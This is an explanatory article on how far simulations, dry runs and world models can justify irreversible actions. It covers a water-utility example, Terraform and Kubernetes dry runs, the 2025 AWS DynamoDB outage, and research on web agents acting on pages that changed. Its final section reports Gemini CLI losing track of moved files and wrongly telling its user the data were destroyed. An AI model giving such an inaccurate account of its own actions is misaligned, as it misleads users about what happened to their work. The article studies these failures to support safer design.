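# Simulated evidence, irreversible actions and staged real-world trials in automated systems

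## What a simulation, a dry run and a prediction can establish

Automated systems change files, move money, reconfigure networks and operate machinery, often with nobody checking each step. Many of them first compute what an action would do, or list the changes it would make, and go ahead if the result looks acceptable. This is sensible for most actions, because if the forecast is wrong, someone can reverse the change and try again. When nobody can reverse the change, more depends on the forecast being right. Engineers in several fields have had to work out how far they can rely on a forecast, and when they must first run a small trial in the real world.

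Suppose a water utility's controller is about to send new firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, to 1,000 motorised valves under a town. The *state* of the network is everything about it at that moment that affects what the update will do, including each valve's firmware version, how far it is open, its battery charge and the pressure in the pipe. The update moves the network from this state to another, a change called a *state transition*. The transition is real if it happens in the physical network and simulated if a computer calculates it with a model.

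A *simulation* is a model that computes what the update would do, without using any real valves. The utility's engineers might build one from the equations of flow and a software copy of the valve's circuit board. A *dry run* uses the real update tool in a mode that reports the intended changes without making them. It would list 1,000 addresses, the file each would receive and the dozen valves that do not respond. Because it reads the live network, it can expose mistakes that a simulation built on last year's inventory would miss. But a dry run does not run the new code on any valve, so it cannot show how that code behaves.

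A *world model* is a model trained on records of past behaviour to predict the next state from the current state and a proposed action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for agents built on large language models, describes the simplest way to use one as a gate on single actions. The agent proposes an action, the world model predicts the outcome, and the agent takes the action only if the model predicts success.

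### Degrees of irreversibility

An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense within the time that matters. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. If the new firmware only changes how often a valve reports its pressure, the controller can send the old version back overnight. If it shuts the valve and leaves it unable to receive commands, a technician has to dig down to it, which may take two days. A household can wait that long, but a dialysis clinic on the same pipe can't, so the shutdown is irreversible for the clinic even though the valve will work again. If the valve opens and floods a cellar, changing the firmware won't restore the ruined furniture.

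Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put such differences on a five-class scale, R0 to R4, for actions that AI agents take through software tools. They set three requirements for exact restoration: the earlier state must have been recorded in full, whoever acted must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A saved copy of the old firmware meets only the first requirement. It can't be written back to a valve that no longer accepts commands, and once a clinic has gone without water, the change has reached outsiders. The scale also has a class for actions that leave a small residue the owner accepts. The top class is disclosure, because an outsider who has read a message still knows what it said after the sender deletes it.

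Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, it recovered the original bytes but erased whatever a colleague had written since. Classifying actions by how hard they are to undo can also be difficult. One of the two authors rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Of these ratings, 75 matched the project's own draft registry and 67 classed the tool as harder to undo than the registry did.

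Working systems tend to use a coarser split. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that responds to computer intrusions. The agent can sever a live session on its own, because an operator can restore it, but it needs explicit human authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential.

### Where the simulated result and the real one part

If a valve's real state is *s* when the update arrives, and the valve responds to an action *a* according to a rule *f*, the real result is *f*(*s*, *a*). The controller needs this result but has only the simulated one, *g*(*s*′, *a*), where *s*′ is the state that somebody typed in or a sensor reported and *g* is the simulation's own rule.

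Two more symbols show where the results can part. Let *s*₀ be the real state when the controller ran its check, some time before it acted. Let *h* be the true response of the valve that the engineers modelled, which may be a different unit from the one in the street. If the result is a number, such as the pressure downstream, the gap *f*(*s*, *a*) − *g*(*s*′, *a*) is exactly the sum of four pieces:

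| Piece of the gap | Source |
|---|---|
| *f*(*s*, *a*) − *f*(*s*₀, *a*) | the target changed after the check |
| *f*(*s*₀, *a*) − *h*(*s*₀, *a*) | the device differs from the one modelled |
| *h*(*s*₀, *a*) − *h*(*s*′, *a*) | the simulation started from the wrong state |
| *h*(*s*′, *a*) − *g*(*s*′, *a*) | the simulation used the wrong transition rule |

When a simulation starts from the wrong state, the cause is often a clerical error. For example, if the inventory lists version 3 of a valve's firmware but a contractor fitted version 2, the simulation tests the upgrade on a valve that differs from the installed one.

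A wrong transition rule is harder to spot than a wrong input. For example, a simulation might have a valve close smoothly when the real motor slams it shut. Stopping the flow so abruptly sends a pressure surge along the pipe and bursts it, which the simulation would fail to predict even if every input were correct.

*Device divergence* means that the device acted on differs from the one modelled or tested. The engineers studied a new valve on a bench, but valve 613 has a replacement motor from another supplier. Each of the 1,000 valves has its own rule *f*, and one simulation may fit only 990 of them.

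The last source is the delay between checking a condition and acting on it, which software engineers call a *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*. Suppose the controller confirms at two o'clock that the standby main is open, a repair crew closes it at five past, and the update goes out at ten past. Even a perfect simulation of the network at two o'clock would not include the closure.

World models have a particular weakness in the transition rule. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training records, which contain only the actions that somebody took. A model trained on years of cautious valve operation has few examples of violent closures, so its predictions about them are extrapolation. Convincing output doesn't show that a model predicts the effects of actions correctly. Of two driving models compared in the paper, the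 one with the better-looking video followed the commanded actions less well. Errors also matter more when a prediction has to run many steps ahead, as *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found for safety risks.

A sound warning doesn't prevent harm if people disregard it. After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003, Boeing engineers ran Crater, a program that estimated damage to heat-shield tiles. *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Crater estimated the foam could have penetrated more than three inches where the tile was less than two inches thick. The assessment team discounted the result, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. Nextgov's *Board blasts shuttle analysis* (2003) reported that one reason for the team's decision was that Crater had overestimated penetration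 in calibration tests with small projectiles.

Crater had not predicted the accident correctly, though. The investigation board, whose findings Spaceflight Now printed, rated the program inadequate for the task and found the critical damage on the wing's leading edge, which was not made of tile. The team had an alarming result from a tool of doubtful accuracy, and they took the doubt as reassurance when it was a reason to look for better evidence.

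### How small the risk must be

To *authorise* an action is to permit it on stated evidence, which demands more than failing to find a reason against it. A simple rule gives the amount. Suppose the utility gains *B* if the update is harmless and loses *L* if it is harmful, both measured against leaving the old firmware in place, and let *p* be the probability of harm given everything the engineers know. The expected gain from acting is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive exactly when

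*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

An operator who could not survive a single large loss would want a stricter limit, since the rule only balances averages.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 candidate updates are harmful. The simulator catches 80 of those and raises no false alarms, so 9,920 updates pass, of which 20 are harmful. Passing therefore lowers the probability that an update is harmful from 1% to about 0.2%. Now let *B* be 1, for a modest saving in battery life, and *L* be 10,000, for a burst main under a hospital. Releasing an update is then worthwhile on average only if the probability of harm is below 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The risk after a pass is still about twenty times that limit, and the utility would lose an average of about 19 units per update if it released every update that passed.

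The decision depends heavily on *L*. If the loss is less than 99 times the benefit, the utility may act without simulating, because a 1% risk is already under the limit. Between 99 and 495 times the benefit, the update is too risky before it passes the simulation but acceptable afterwards. Above 495 times, the utility needs something more, such as a staged release that starts with a few valves.

This reasoning depends on the 0.2% probability that a real action fails after its simulation passes, which can be known only by comparing simulated passes with real outcomes. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this probability False Clearance Risk and measures it for lights in a smart home. A simulator passed all 240 light-switching trials, but in 42 of them (17.5%) a camera showed the light still in its old state at the scheduled check. All the lights were in the correct state once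 they had settled.

These were harmless delays of under a second in one home. At two other sites the group found no false clearances in the devices' reports or final states, though the cameras there could not time sub-second effects. The same simulated pass was excellent evidence that a light would go off, but weaker evidence that it would be off a tenth of a second later. That weaker evidence is what matters for the valves if a pump starts as soon as the controller registers a valve as open.

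### More runs, same model

The error in a simulated estimate is the sum of sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and model error, which does not depend on the number of runs. Suppose new firmware would jam 3% of real valves but jams 1% of simulated ones because the model leaves out rust. After 1,000 runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. After 100,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.03 points, but the estimate is still about 1%. The extra runs can do harm if someone sees the narrow interval around the wrong figure and stops asking about rust.

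A second simulator may catch errors in the first if another team built it and made different mistakes, but this needs checking. When Zhan and colleagues compared a second smart-home simulator with the recorded physical outcomes, it never disagreed with the first on any case that both could handle. Requiring both to pass lowered the false clearance rate by 1.25 percentage points, and only because the second simulator's clock was too coarse to evaluate a quarter of the cases. The two simulators shared errors that only the camera revealed.

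### Why a failed simulation can be enough to stop

The engineers can treat a simulated failure more simply. Under the generous assumption above that the simulator raises no false alarms, a failed update is certainly harmful. If the simulator instead wrongly fails 5% of the harmless updates, 495 harmless updates fail along with 80 harmful ones, and a failed update has only a 14% chance of being harmful. A failure is still a good reason to stop, because 14% is more than a thousand times the limit.

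So a mediocre simulator can justify a stop without justifying a release, because the losses from a mistake differ. The utility loses *B*, some battery life, if the stop is a mistake, and *L* if the release is.

This asymmetry weakens where waiting is dangerous. If intruders are already exploiting a flaw in the old firmware, *B* includes the attacks that the update would prevent, so the limit rises and a doubtful alarm may no longer justify stopping the update.

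A controller should also distinguish between missing facts and confirmed violations. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes control software that can withhold permission with either of two verdicts. HOLD means that required facts are missing, and the same plan may continue once somebody has observed them. REJECT means that reliable facts confirm a violation, which favourable facts about something else cannot override. The verdict is HOLD if nobody could read a valve's battery level, and REJECT if engineers have confirmed that the update drives the pressure past the pipe's rating. Recording both verdicts as "not approved" loses the information about what to do next. Software that records missing facts as "no problem found" has authorised an action without evidence.

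### The case for simulating

Simulation can test conditions that would be unacceptable to create in a real trial. Engineers can burst a simulated water main a thousand times in hard frost with two pumps out of service, which no utility would do to a real one. A real trial on ten valves in mild weather gives no information about frost. Each simulated run also uses few resources, so a team can explore combinations that nobody had thought likely. A rehearsal should therefore come before most irreversible actions, even where its results are not enough to authorise them.

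Two systems use simulation to stop bad actions, which requires less accuracy than any other use of simulation. *ChainClaw* (2026) describes an agent for blockchain transactions, which are irreversible once the network executes them. The agent must simulate a plan before committing to it, and it must revise the plan if the result is unsafe. In *SENTINEL-RL*, the agent first tries each countermeasure on a digital twin, a running copy of the network, to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only active name server, which would leave the machines unable to find one another.

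Simulation can also be enough to permit an action when the loss is small, as in the middle band of the example, or when people have tested the model well enough against reality for the intended use. Regulators let a simulator replace animal tests of insulin controllers for the second reason. People have long disagreed about how well a model must be tested.

### Whether anyone can validate a model

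*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes the sceptical case most sharply. It argues that groundwater and geochemical models, some of which governments were using to argue that nuclear waste would stay put, cannot be verified in the sense of being shown to be true. The argument starts from the difference between closed systems, such as mathematical proofs, in which every component is fixed and known, and open ones. A model of an aquifer is open because its inputs are incompletely known, its measurements come from a smaller scale than its equations describe, and using the instruments involves further assumptions. The firmware's arithmetic is closed in this sense, and a programmer may be able to prove it correct, but the pipes and the soil around them are open.

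Agreement with observation does not close the system or prove the model right, because a wrong model can produce the same match. Inferring that a model is right because the data match it is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Two errors may cancel, and often nobody can tell that they have. In the terms of the table above, a simulation that starts with too low a pressure and also underestimates how far the valve reduces it may match the real figure exactly, then go wrong as soon as one of the two errors changes. A failed match does show that something in the model is faulty, though not what. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists checked a groundwater model's forecasts years later. The forecasts were inaccurate in all five.

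"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (1994) rejects the terms "verified" and "validated" because they encourage officials to treat a model's results as guaranteed. According to the paper, models are still useful for showing which quantities matter most and where to measure next, and a model becomes more credible as more observations, of more kinds, agree with it.

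Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replied that this expects validation to do something it isn't meant to do. In the engineering sense, validating a model means showing that it meets stated performance requirements for a stated purpose in a stated context. The answer is yes or no, and a yes does not establish that the model is true. Rykiel granted that a model can predict well even if its mechanism is wrong. If the context changes, the model has to be validated again. How much confidence a user needs depends partly on the consequences of the decision.

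Thirty years later, Andréassian (2023) reviewed the dispute in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* and recommended judging a model's ability to explain separately from its ability to predict. He also recalled a demanding test that the hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed in 1986, in which modellers fit a model to dry years and test it on wet ones. The utility could similarly tune its simulation on summer data and test it on winter data.

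Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of a word, but part of it matters to anyone who has to authorise something. Rykiel's definition is the usable one, because a permission rule needs a criterion that a model can pass or fail. The sceptics' objection still applies to context, since a test on past updates counts only if the next update is similar enough to them. Oefinger and colleagues address this in their proposed standard for learned simulators. The developer must declare the conditions under which the model's results hold, and the model must detect and refuse cases outside them. At the top level, somebody must also have shown by measurement that success in simulation goes with success in reality.

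Under the permission rule, with a loss of 10,000 and 1% of updates harmful, passing the simulation would be enough to permit a valve update only if the simulator caught slightly more than 99% of harmful updates. To show that with 95% confidence, the engineers would have to test the simulator on about 300 updates known to be harmful on real valves, and it would have to catch every one. Few utilities have such a set of updates. Even with one, the result would apply to the next harmful update only if that update resembled those 300.

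## Acting on an outdated check: infrastructure plans, the Amazon outage of 2025 and web agents

The water utility could avoid part of this difficulty by checking the live network just before it acts. This dry run uses the current state of the valves, so nobody has to show that a model resembles them. But a repair crew may still close the standby main between the check and the action, an interval called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

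Every day, cloud engineers rehearse changes to servers and databases with dry runs, and hours can pass between the dry run and the real change.

### What an infrastructure dry run computes

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, lets engineers describe servers, networks and databases in text files, then creates or alters the real ones to match. Its `plan` command performs a dry run. As HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains, Terraform reads the current state of existing objects, compares it with the text files and proposes changes that would make the two match, without carrying them out. An engineer reads the list and, if it looks right, runs `apply` to make the changes.

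The list matters most for changes that are hard to undo. Terraform can't alter some settings in place, so it destroys the object and builds a new one. An engineer who meant to change one database setting may learn from the plan that Terraform would delete the database and create an empty one.

A plan also leaves some values blank. A cloud provider assigns a new server's identifier when it creates the server, so Terraform can't print it beforehand and writes "(known after apply)" instead. According to HashiCorp's *References to Named Values*, adding a known value to an unknown one gives an unknown result, and if Terraform needs an unknown value to look something up, it postpones the lookup until `apply`. Some mistakes therefore appear only when `apply` fails, possibly with half the changes already made.

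Terraform guarantees only that `apply` will either do what the plan listed or stop with an error. To keep that guarantee, the plug-ins that connect Terraform to each cloud service must assume the worst about values the plan leaves blank. If replacing a server might force the replacement of an address attached to it, the plug-in must list both replacements, even if the second turns out to be unnecessary. If the plug-in listed only an update to the address and then discovered during `apply` that the address needed replacing, Terraform would stop. The guarantee doesn't cover the effects on customers of a server that Terraform replaces exactly as planned.

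Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs across many machines, has a server-side dry run that goes further in one respect. The live control server puts the request through the same permission checks, automatic edits and validation as a real one, and stops just before saving the result. This catches requests that the system's own rules would reject. But the dry run doesn't start the program, so it can't show whether the machines have room for it or whether it crashes on startup. Some values that the server generates, such as identifiers, will also differ in the real run.

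CloudFormation, a tool from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), can preview an update as a change set. The change set lists the objects that the update would add, modify or remove, and whether a modification would replace the object. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the previous one and doesn't read the live objects, so it misses changes made by hand. It also doesn't guarantee that the update will succeed, because the account may lack a permission or reach a quota. Once an engineer executes one change set, CloudFormation deletes the others for the same group of objects, since they describe a starting point that no longer exists.

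### What Terraform's stale-plan check detects

Teams often save a Terraform plan to a file so that a colleague can review it before an automated job applies it. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, passing the file to `apply` counts as approval, so Terraform carries out the plan without prompting for confirmation, even when it includes deletions.

Terraform keeps a description of the objects it manages, which HashiCorp calls the "state". Every version of the state has the same lineage, an identifier that doesn't change, and a serial number that increases with each version. A reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that a saved plan contains both values and that both must exactly match the latest state when `apply` runs. If the serial number has increased since the plan was saved, Terraform refuses to apply it.

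This check compares one document with another, not with the real server. It detects when a colleague's Terraform run has altered the record, but not when a colleague has altered the server through the cloud provider's own controls, because `apply` doesn't reread the real objects when it works from a saved plan.

In a test described in *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021), a practitioner saved a plan to enlarge a server from Amazon's "micro" size to "medium", changed the server to "small" with Amazon's command-line tool, and then applied the saved plan. Terraform made the server medium without detecting the intervening change. If a colleague had resized the server to deal with an emergency, the same sequence would have undone that fix.

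The check also misses changes to anything Terraform doesn't manage, such as software installed on a virtual machine, as HashiCorp's *detecting and managing drift with terraform* notes. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns that Terraform can't determine whether the login used for `apply` reaches the same account as the login used for the plan. A team could then review a plan for a test account and apply it to the one that serves customers.

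Terraform can also reject a plan needlessly. The user kansberry ran two automated jobs at once on a shared set of files. The first job found nothing to change, yet Terraform rejected the second job's plan as stale. The other member replied that a run without changes can't produce a new version of the record, which left the rejection unexplained.

### How an old plan emptied Amazon's address record

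In October 2025, AWS suffered a long outage that began with an outdated check in a system that ran without human approval. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names into the numerical addresses of machines. In the Northern Virginia region, DynamoDB's name points to a large and changing set of load balancers, which share out incoming requests, so AWS automated the upkeep of the name's directory entries.

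AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. A DNS Enactor puts the plan into the directory. Three Enactors do this independently, in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to each of DynamoDB's addresses in turn. If another Enactor is updating the same address, it retries until it succeeds. This is normally quick, but on the night of 19 October one Enactor had unusually long delays while the Planner kept producing plans. The table shows the sequence of events, with invented plan numbers.

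| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan behind the main regional address |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 101 is newer than plan 100 | | 100 |
| Keeps retrying other addresses | Applies plan 140 to every address | 140 |
| Reaches the main address and applies plan 101 | Begins to clean up old plans | 101 |
| | Deletes plan 101 because it is many generations old | None |

At 11:48 pm Pacific time, the deletion removed every numerical address for the regional name. Losing the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a later plan, so engineers had to repair the empty record by hand.

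Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the old plan was faulty when the Planner wrote it. A dry run at that time would have listed a reasonable set of load balancers. The individual writes were also sound, because Enactors change the directory through transactions, which ensure that an address receives the whole of one plan. But the check that the plan was new took place outside the transaction. Its result was correct at the start but wrong by the time the slow Enactor reached the main address. The clean-up relied on a similar assumption, that a plan so old could not be in use.

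Engineers traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 am and restored them by 2:25 am. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes, as old copies of the records expired. The deletion was reversible, but undoing it took more than two and a half hours, and other services had failed by then.

Virtual servers already running in EC2, AWS's server-rental service, stayed healthy, but attempts to start new ones failed. Management programs hold leases on the physical servers and have to check in with each server every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. During the outage the leases slowly lapsed. When DynamoDB came back, the programs had so many leases to re-establish that their attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They cut the incoming work, restarted some of the programs and had re-established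 every lease by 5:28 am.

New servers then started without working network connections because the system that distributes network settings had a backlog. AWS's load-balancing service ran health checks on these servers, and the checks sometimes failed even when the servers were healthy. The automation took those servers out of service and put them back when the next check passed. Engineers stopped part of this at 9:36 am by switching off an automatic response to failed checks. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it began. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* reported that some customers had trouble for up to 15 hours.

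AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before switching them back on, but it did not describe the fix. For EC2, it planned to test the lease-recovery procedure and to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue. It also planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

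The capacity limit would restrict the damage even if a check gave the wrong answer. The DNS change had no comparable limit. AWS used a single plan for the region to simplify capacity management, and one bad write cut off every program that needed a new connection through the main address.

### Web pages that change while an agent is planning

An AI agent that works through a web browser has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It looks at a page, sends what it sees to a language model, waits for a decision and then clicks or types. The page can change before the agent acts. Researchers have only begun to study this problem, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists two papers on it.

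One of these is by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, who give an exact condition for failure. Let *s*_c be the state of the page at the time of the check and *s*_u its state at the time of use. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the element or value to which an action *a* refers when the page is in state *s*. The agent fails when

*s*_c ≠ *s*_u and Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u).

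The second half is there because most changes don't matter. For example, if an advertisement at the foot of the page refreshes, the state changes but the click still lands on the intended button.

In one of their cases, a user asks the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy. While it is deciding, the page updates the price to $700. The purchase button hasn't moved and the next page doesn't display the new price, so the agent clicks as planned and buys a ticket that exceeds the user's limit.

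The team tested ten open-source agents on nine pages it had built and on five real websites. Three of the built pages change their layout, for example when a subscription notice appears over a link. Four change their data, such as a price or the number of items in stock. Two involve something that expires, such as a one-time password. On the real sites, the agents dealt with rotating promotions at eBay and Amazon, live prices at Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people were editing.

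All ten agents failed on at least one type of change, and seven failed in all 14 cases. The other three withstood layout changes because they select an element through the page's code instead of clicking at a position on the screen. If the link moves, they still click it, and if it disappears, the action usually fails harmlessly. But these three failed every case with changed data or an expired code, because selecting the right button does not protect against a change in the price beside it.

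These results don't show how often agents fail in everyday use, because Jiang and colleagues scheduled the pages they built to change while an agent was likely to be planning. In the live-price cases, they counted reporting an outdated price as a failure, which is a much smaller mistake than buying an expensive ticket.

### Checking again just before the click

To address this, the team monitors the page while the agent plans and validates it immediately before the agent acts. Two functions built into browsers record changes to the page's structure and text, and to the size of its visible elements. The agent acts only if nothing has been recorded by the time it is ready. Otherwise, it abandons the action and alerts the user.

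The group tested validation on one of the ten agents, running each of the 14 cases ten times and counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. Without validation, all 14 cases failed, and instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. With validation, none failed. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds per action, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for a typical step of the model's reasoning.

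About 0.13 seconds still passed between the agent's last check of the page and its click. Jiang and colleagues modelled the chance that the page would change in that gap. If the agent may finish planning at any moment within a five-second span, and the page changes once during that span, the chance is at most 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In two sets of 1,000 real trials, with changes timed to fall around the end of planning, the agent went wrong twice in one set and three times in the other.

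The perfect score in the 14 cases measures only whether an outdated action went through, so an agent that stops and never buys the ticket gets full marks. The validator's test is also cruder than the definition of failure. It looks for almost any change to the page (*s*_c ≠ *s*_u), apart from purely cosmetic ones, without checking whether the change affects the action.

The team acknowledges that harmless updates will cause unnecessary pauses but doesn't say how many, and there could be a lot on a busy page. If recorded changes arrived at random, every five seconds on average, and the agent needed ten seconds to plan, only about 14% of its attempts would go through.

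Jiang and colleagues also suggest having a language model look at the page after each action and judge whether the result fits the intention, a step that some agents skip entirely. This would require another model call each time, and the judgement could be wrong. The check could catch a click that opened the wrong article, but it would reveal a mistaken non-refundable purchase too late to undo it.

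*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the other paper in the survey, is about gaps between consecutive tool calls. An agent might see that three o'clock is free on a calendar, then try to book it after somebody else has taken the slot. Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and judged 56 of them vulnerable to this problem. Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences that their agent produced.

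Fusing two calls into one tool had a larger effect, cutting the average gap in the messaging tasks from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three measures, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is a drop from roughly eight cases to five, which is too small to rule out chance.

### What each remedy leaves open

The value of rechecking depends on how fast the system changes. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the probability of at least one during a gap of length *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). At an average of one relevant change an hour, a plan that waits an hour for review has a 63% chance of being out of date. A ten-second gap reduces this to about 0.3%, and a 0.13-second gap to about 0.004%. The utility's limit for updating a valve was a 0.01% risk of harm, because the possible loss was 10,000 times the benefit. If every missed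 change did harm, the utility would have to act within about a third of a second of its last check, and a delay that long would use up the whole risk allowance.

The formula assumes that the length of the gap is unrelated to the changes. At AWS the two were connected, because an Enactor has to wait when another one is updating the same address, so the gap tends to grow when other programs are making changes. A team that measures the gap on a quiet day will underestimate the risk.

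A recheck can also return old information. Cloud services keep copies of their data on many machines, and a request may reach a copy that hasn't yet received the latest change. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* describes cases where Terraform creates an object and then can't find it, often for this reason.

Rechecking also complicates human approval, because if the recheck finds a change, nobody has approved the resulting plan. In one way of using HashiCorp's hosted service, engineers can't apply the plan they reviewed and have to start a new run, which HashiCorp warns may make changes they never had the chance to review.

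Version numbers let the system receiving an update reject it if something has changed since the check. In Kubernetes, an update to an individual object can carry the version number that the program last read, and the server rejects the update if the object now has a different one. AWS's plans were already ordered from older to newer. If the directory had accepted a plan only when it was newer than the one in force at that instant, the slow Enactor's write would have failed.

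It is hard to decide how much of a system one version number should cover. Suppose each valve in a water network has its own number. One program shuts valve 12 after checking that valve 13 is open, while another shuts valve 13 after checking that valve 12 is open. Neither program finds a new number on the valve it is about to change, so both succeed, and the houses that relied on one of the two being open have no water. A single number for the whole network would prevent this, but then a trivial change to any valve would block every pending action. Terraform's record is closer to this single-number design. When a team applies one plan and the record changes, all other plans based on that record become invalid, even if they concern unrelated servers.

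A lock keeps other programs out from the time of the check until the action is finished. Terraform can lock its record this way, which protects against other Terraform runs but not against a colleague using Amazon's own tools. Holding a lock during a long review would also delay urgent repairs. If the program holding the lock crashes, somebody has to release it, so designers often use leases, which are locks that expire. However, a slow program may carry on after its lease has expired, much as the slow Enactor carried on after its check had gone stale. The target can prevent this by numbering the leases and refusing any command that comes with an old number. Renewing a large number of lapsed leases can also cause a separate failure, as it did with AWS's EC2.

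The strongest protection is to make the check and the action one indivisible step. Many databases can do this, for example by reducing the stock of an item only if some is left. Fusing the tools for checking and acting, as Lilienthal and Hong did, gives weaker protection unless the service behind the fused tool treats the two calls as one step, because someone else could still make a change in the 0.07 seconds that remain between them.

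Browsers don't offer agents such a step. Jiang and colleagues propose that a browser could briefly freeze part of a page, or accept a click with a condition attached and refuse the click if the condition no longer holds. Even that might not be enough for the plane ticket, because the seller sets the price on its own computers. The agent would need to send the seller an order to buy only at $600 or less. Stock exchanges accept such orders, called limit orders, but most online shops don't.

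A utility can't stop a town's water network from changing between a check and the update that relies on it. A valve's firmware could test the pressure at its own inlet just before the valve moves, but it can't keep the standby main open on the other side of town. The utility can ask repair crews to leave the main alone for an hour, but that is a lock that depends on people, and it can't prevent a pipe from bursting. Updating ten valves at a time, with a fresh check before each batch, at least limits how many streets a missed change can affect. The results of each batch also go out of date. Ten successful updates on Monday are good evidence that the firmware works on those ten valves, but somebody still has to check on Tuesday that the standby main is open.

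## Agents that mistook the state of the real system

In the Amazon outage, the slow program's check was correct when it ran but later went out of date. An AI agent can also work from a description of the system that was never correct, because it didn't check the system or checked the wrong thing.

This kind of error received wide publicity in 2025 and 2026, when coding agents appeared to destroy their users' data. In two of the best-known cases, the agent also wrongly said that the data were permanently lost.

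### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was comparing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025) reports that Gupta was not a developer and that his files were only experiments. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The files disappeared from the old folder, Gupta couldn't find a new one on his desktop, and the agent told him that it had lost his data.

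Gupta published an analysis of how the agent had destroyed the files, but they still existed. A discussion among programmers on the site frontpage quotes a later reply in which Gupta said he had found them in the top-level folder of his C drive. Much of the published record doesn't reflect this. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) reported a permanent loss, and the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* still describes one.

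The agent began correctly by noting that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it, and proposing to create the new folder first and then move the files. It ran `mkdir`, which makes a folder, with the address `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The two dots mean "the folder above this one", which should have been the desktop. Next it ran `move *`, where the asterisk stands for every file, with the same address. That command leaves subfolders behind, so the agent tried to move those separately. According to the transcript recounted in Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent then listed the old folder, saw no files and declared this stage complete.

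The table sets the state the agent worked from beside two versions of the real one.

| Step | State the agent assumed | Real state in Gupta's first analysis | Real state, given where the files turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | An empty new folder is on the desktop | There is no new folder | There is no new folder where Gupta looked, though there may be one elsewhere |
| Move the files | All the files are in the new folder | Each file has overwritten the one before, and only the last is left | The files have left the old folder for somewhere other than the desktop |
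| List the old folder | It has no files because the move worked | It has no files because the move destroyed them | It has no files because they are somewhere else |
| Undo the move | The files are in the new folder, ready to go back | There is almost nothing to move back | The files exist, but not at the address the agent is using |

Gupta's first analysis depends on how the Windows `move` command treats its destination. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file in it, but if nothing has that name, the command renames the file to it. In Gupta's account, the agent failed to create the folder, so the first file was renamed "anuraag_xyz project" and each later file replaced the one before it.

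Gupta had warned readers that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. Several programmers in the discussion thought it was wrong. They pointed out that Windows won't move several files to a destination that doesn't exist, because it can't turn many files into one. Overwriting would also have left a single file named "anuraag_xyz project", but the listing showed no such file. One critic, however, claimed that Windows would create the missing folder by itself. Another suggested that `mkdir` had created the folder, but in an unexpected place, because the two dots led up from a different starting point. Gupta's later discovery fits that suggestion much better than overwriting, but it doesn't show which command moved the files to the top of the drive.

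The kind of overwriting Gupta described can happen in other circumstances. When a user moves files one at a time to the same folder that doesn't exist, Windows prompts before replacing a file, but not when the commands run from a batch file, a saved list of commands. The equivalent Linux command replaces a single file without prompting by default. An agent that wrote a script to move files individually could lose all but the last.

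### Reading back after a write

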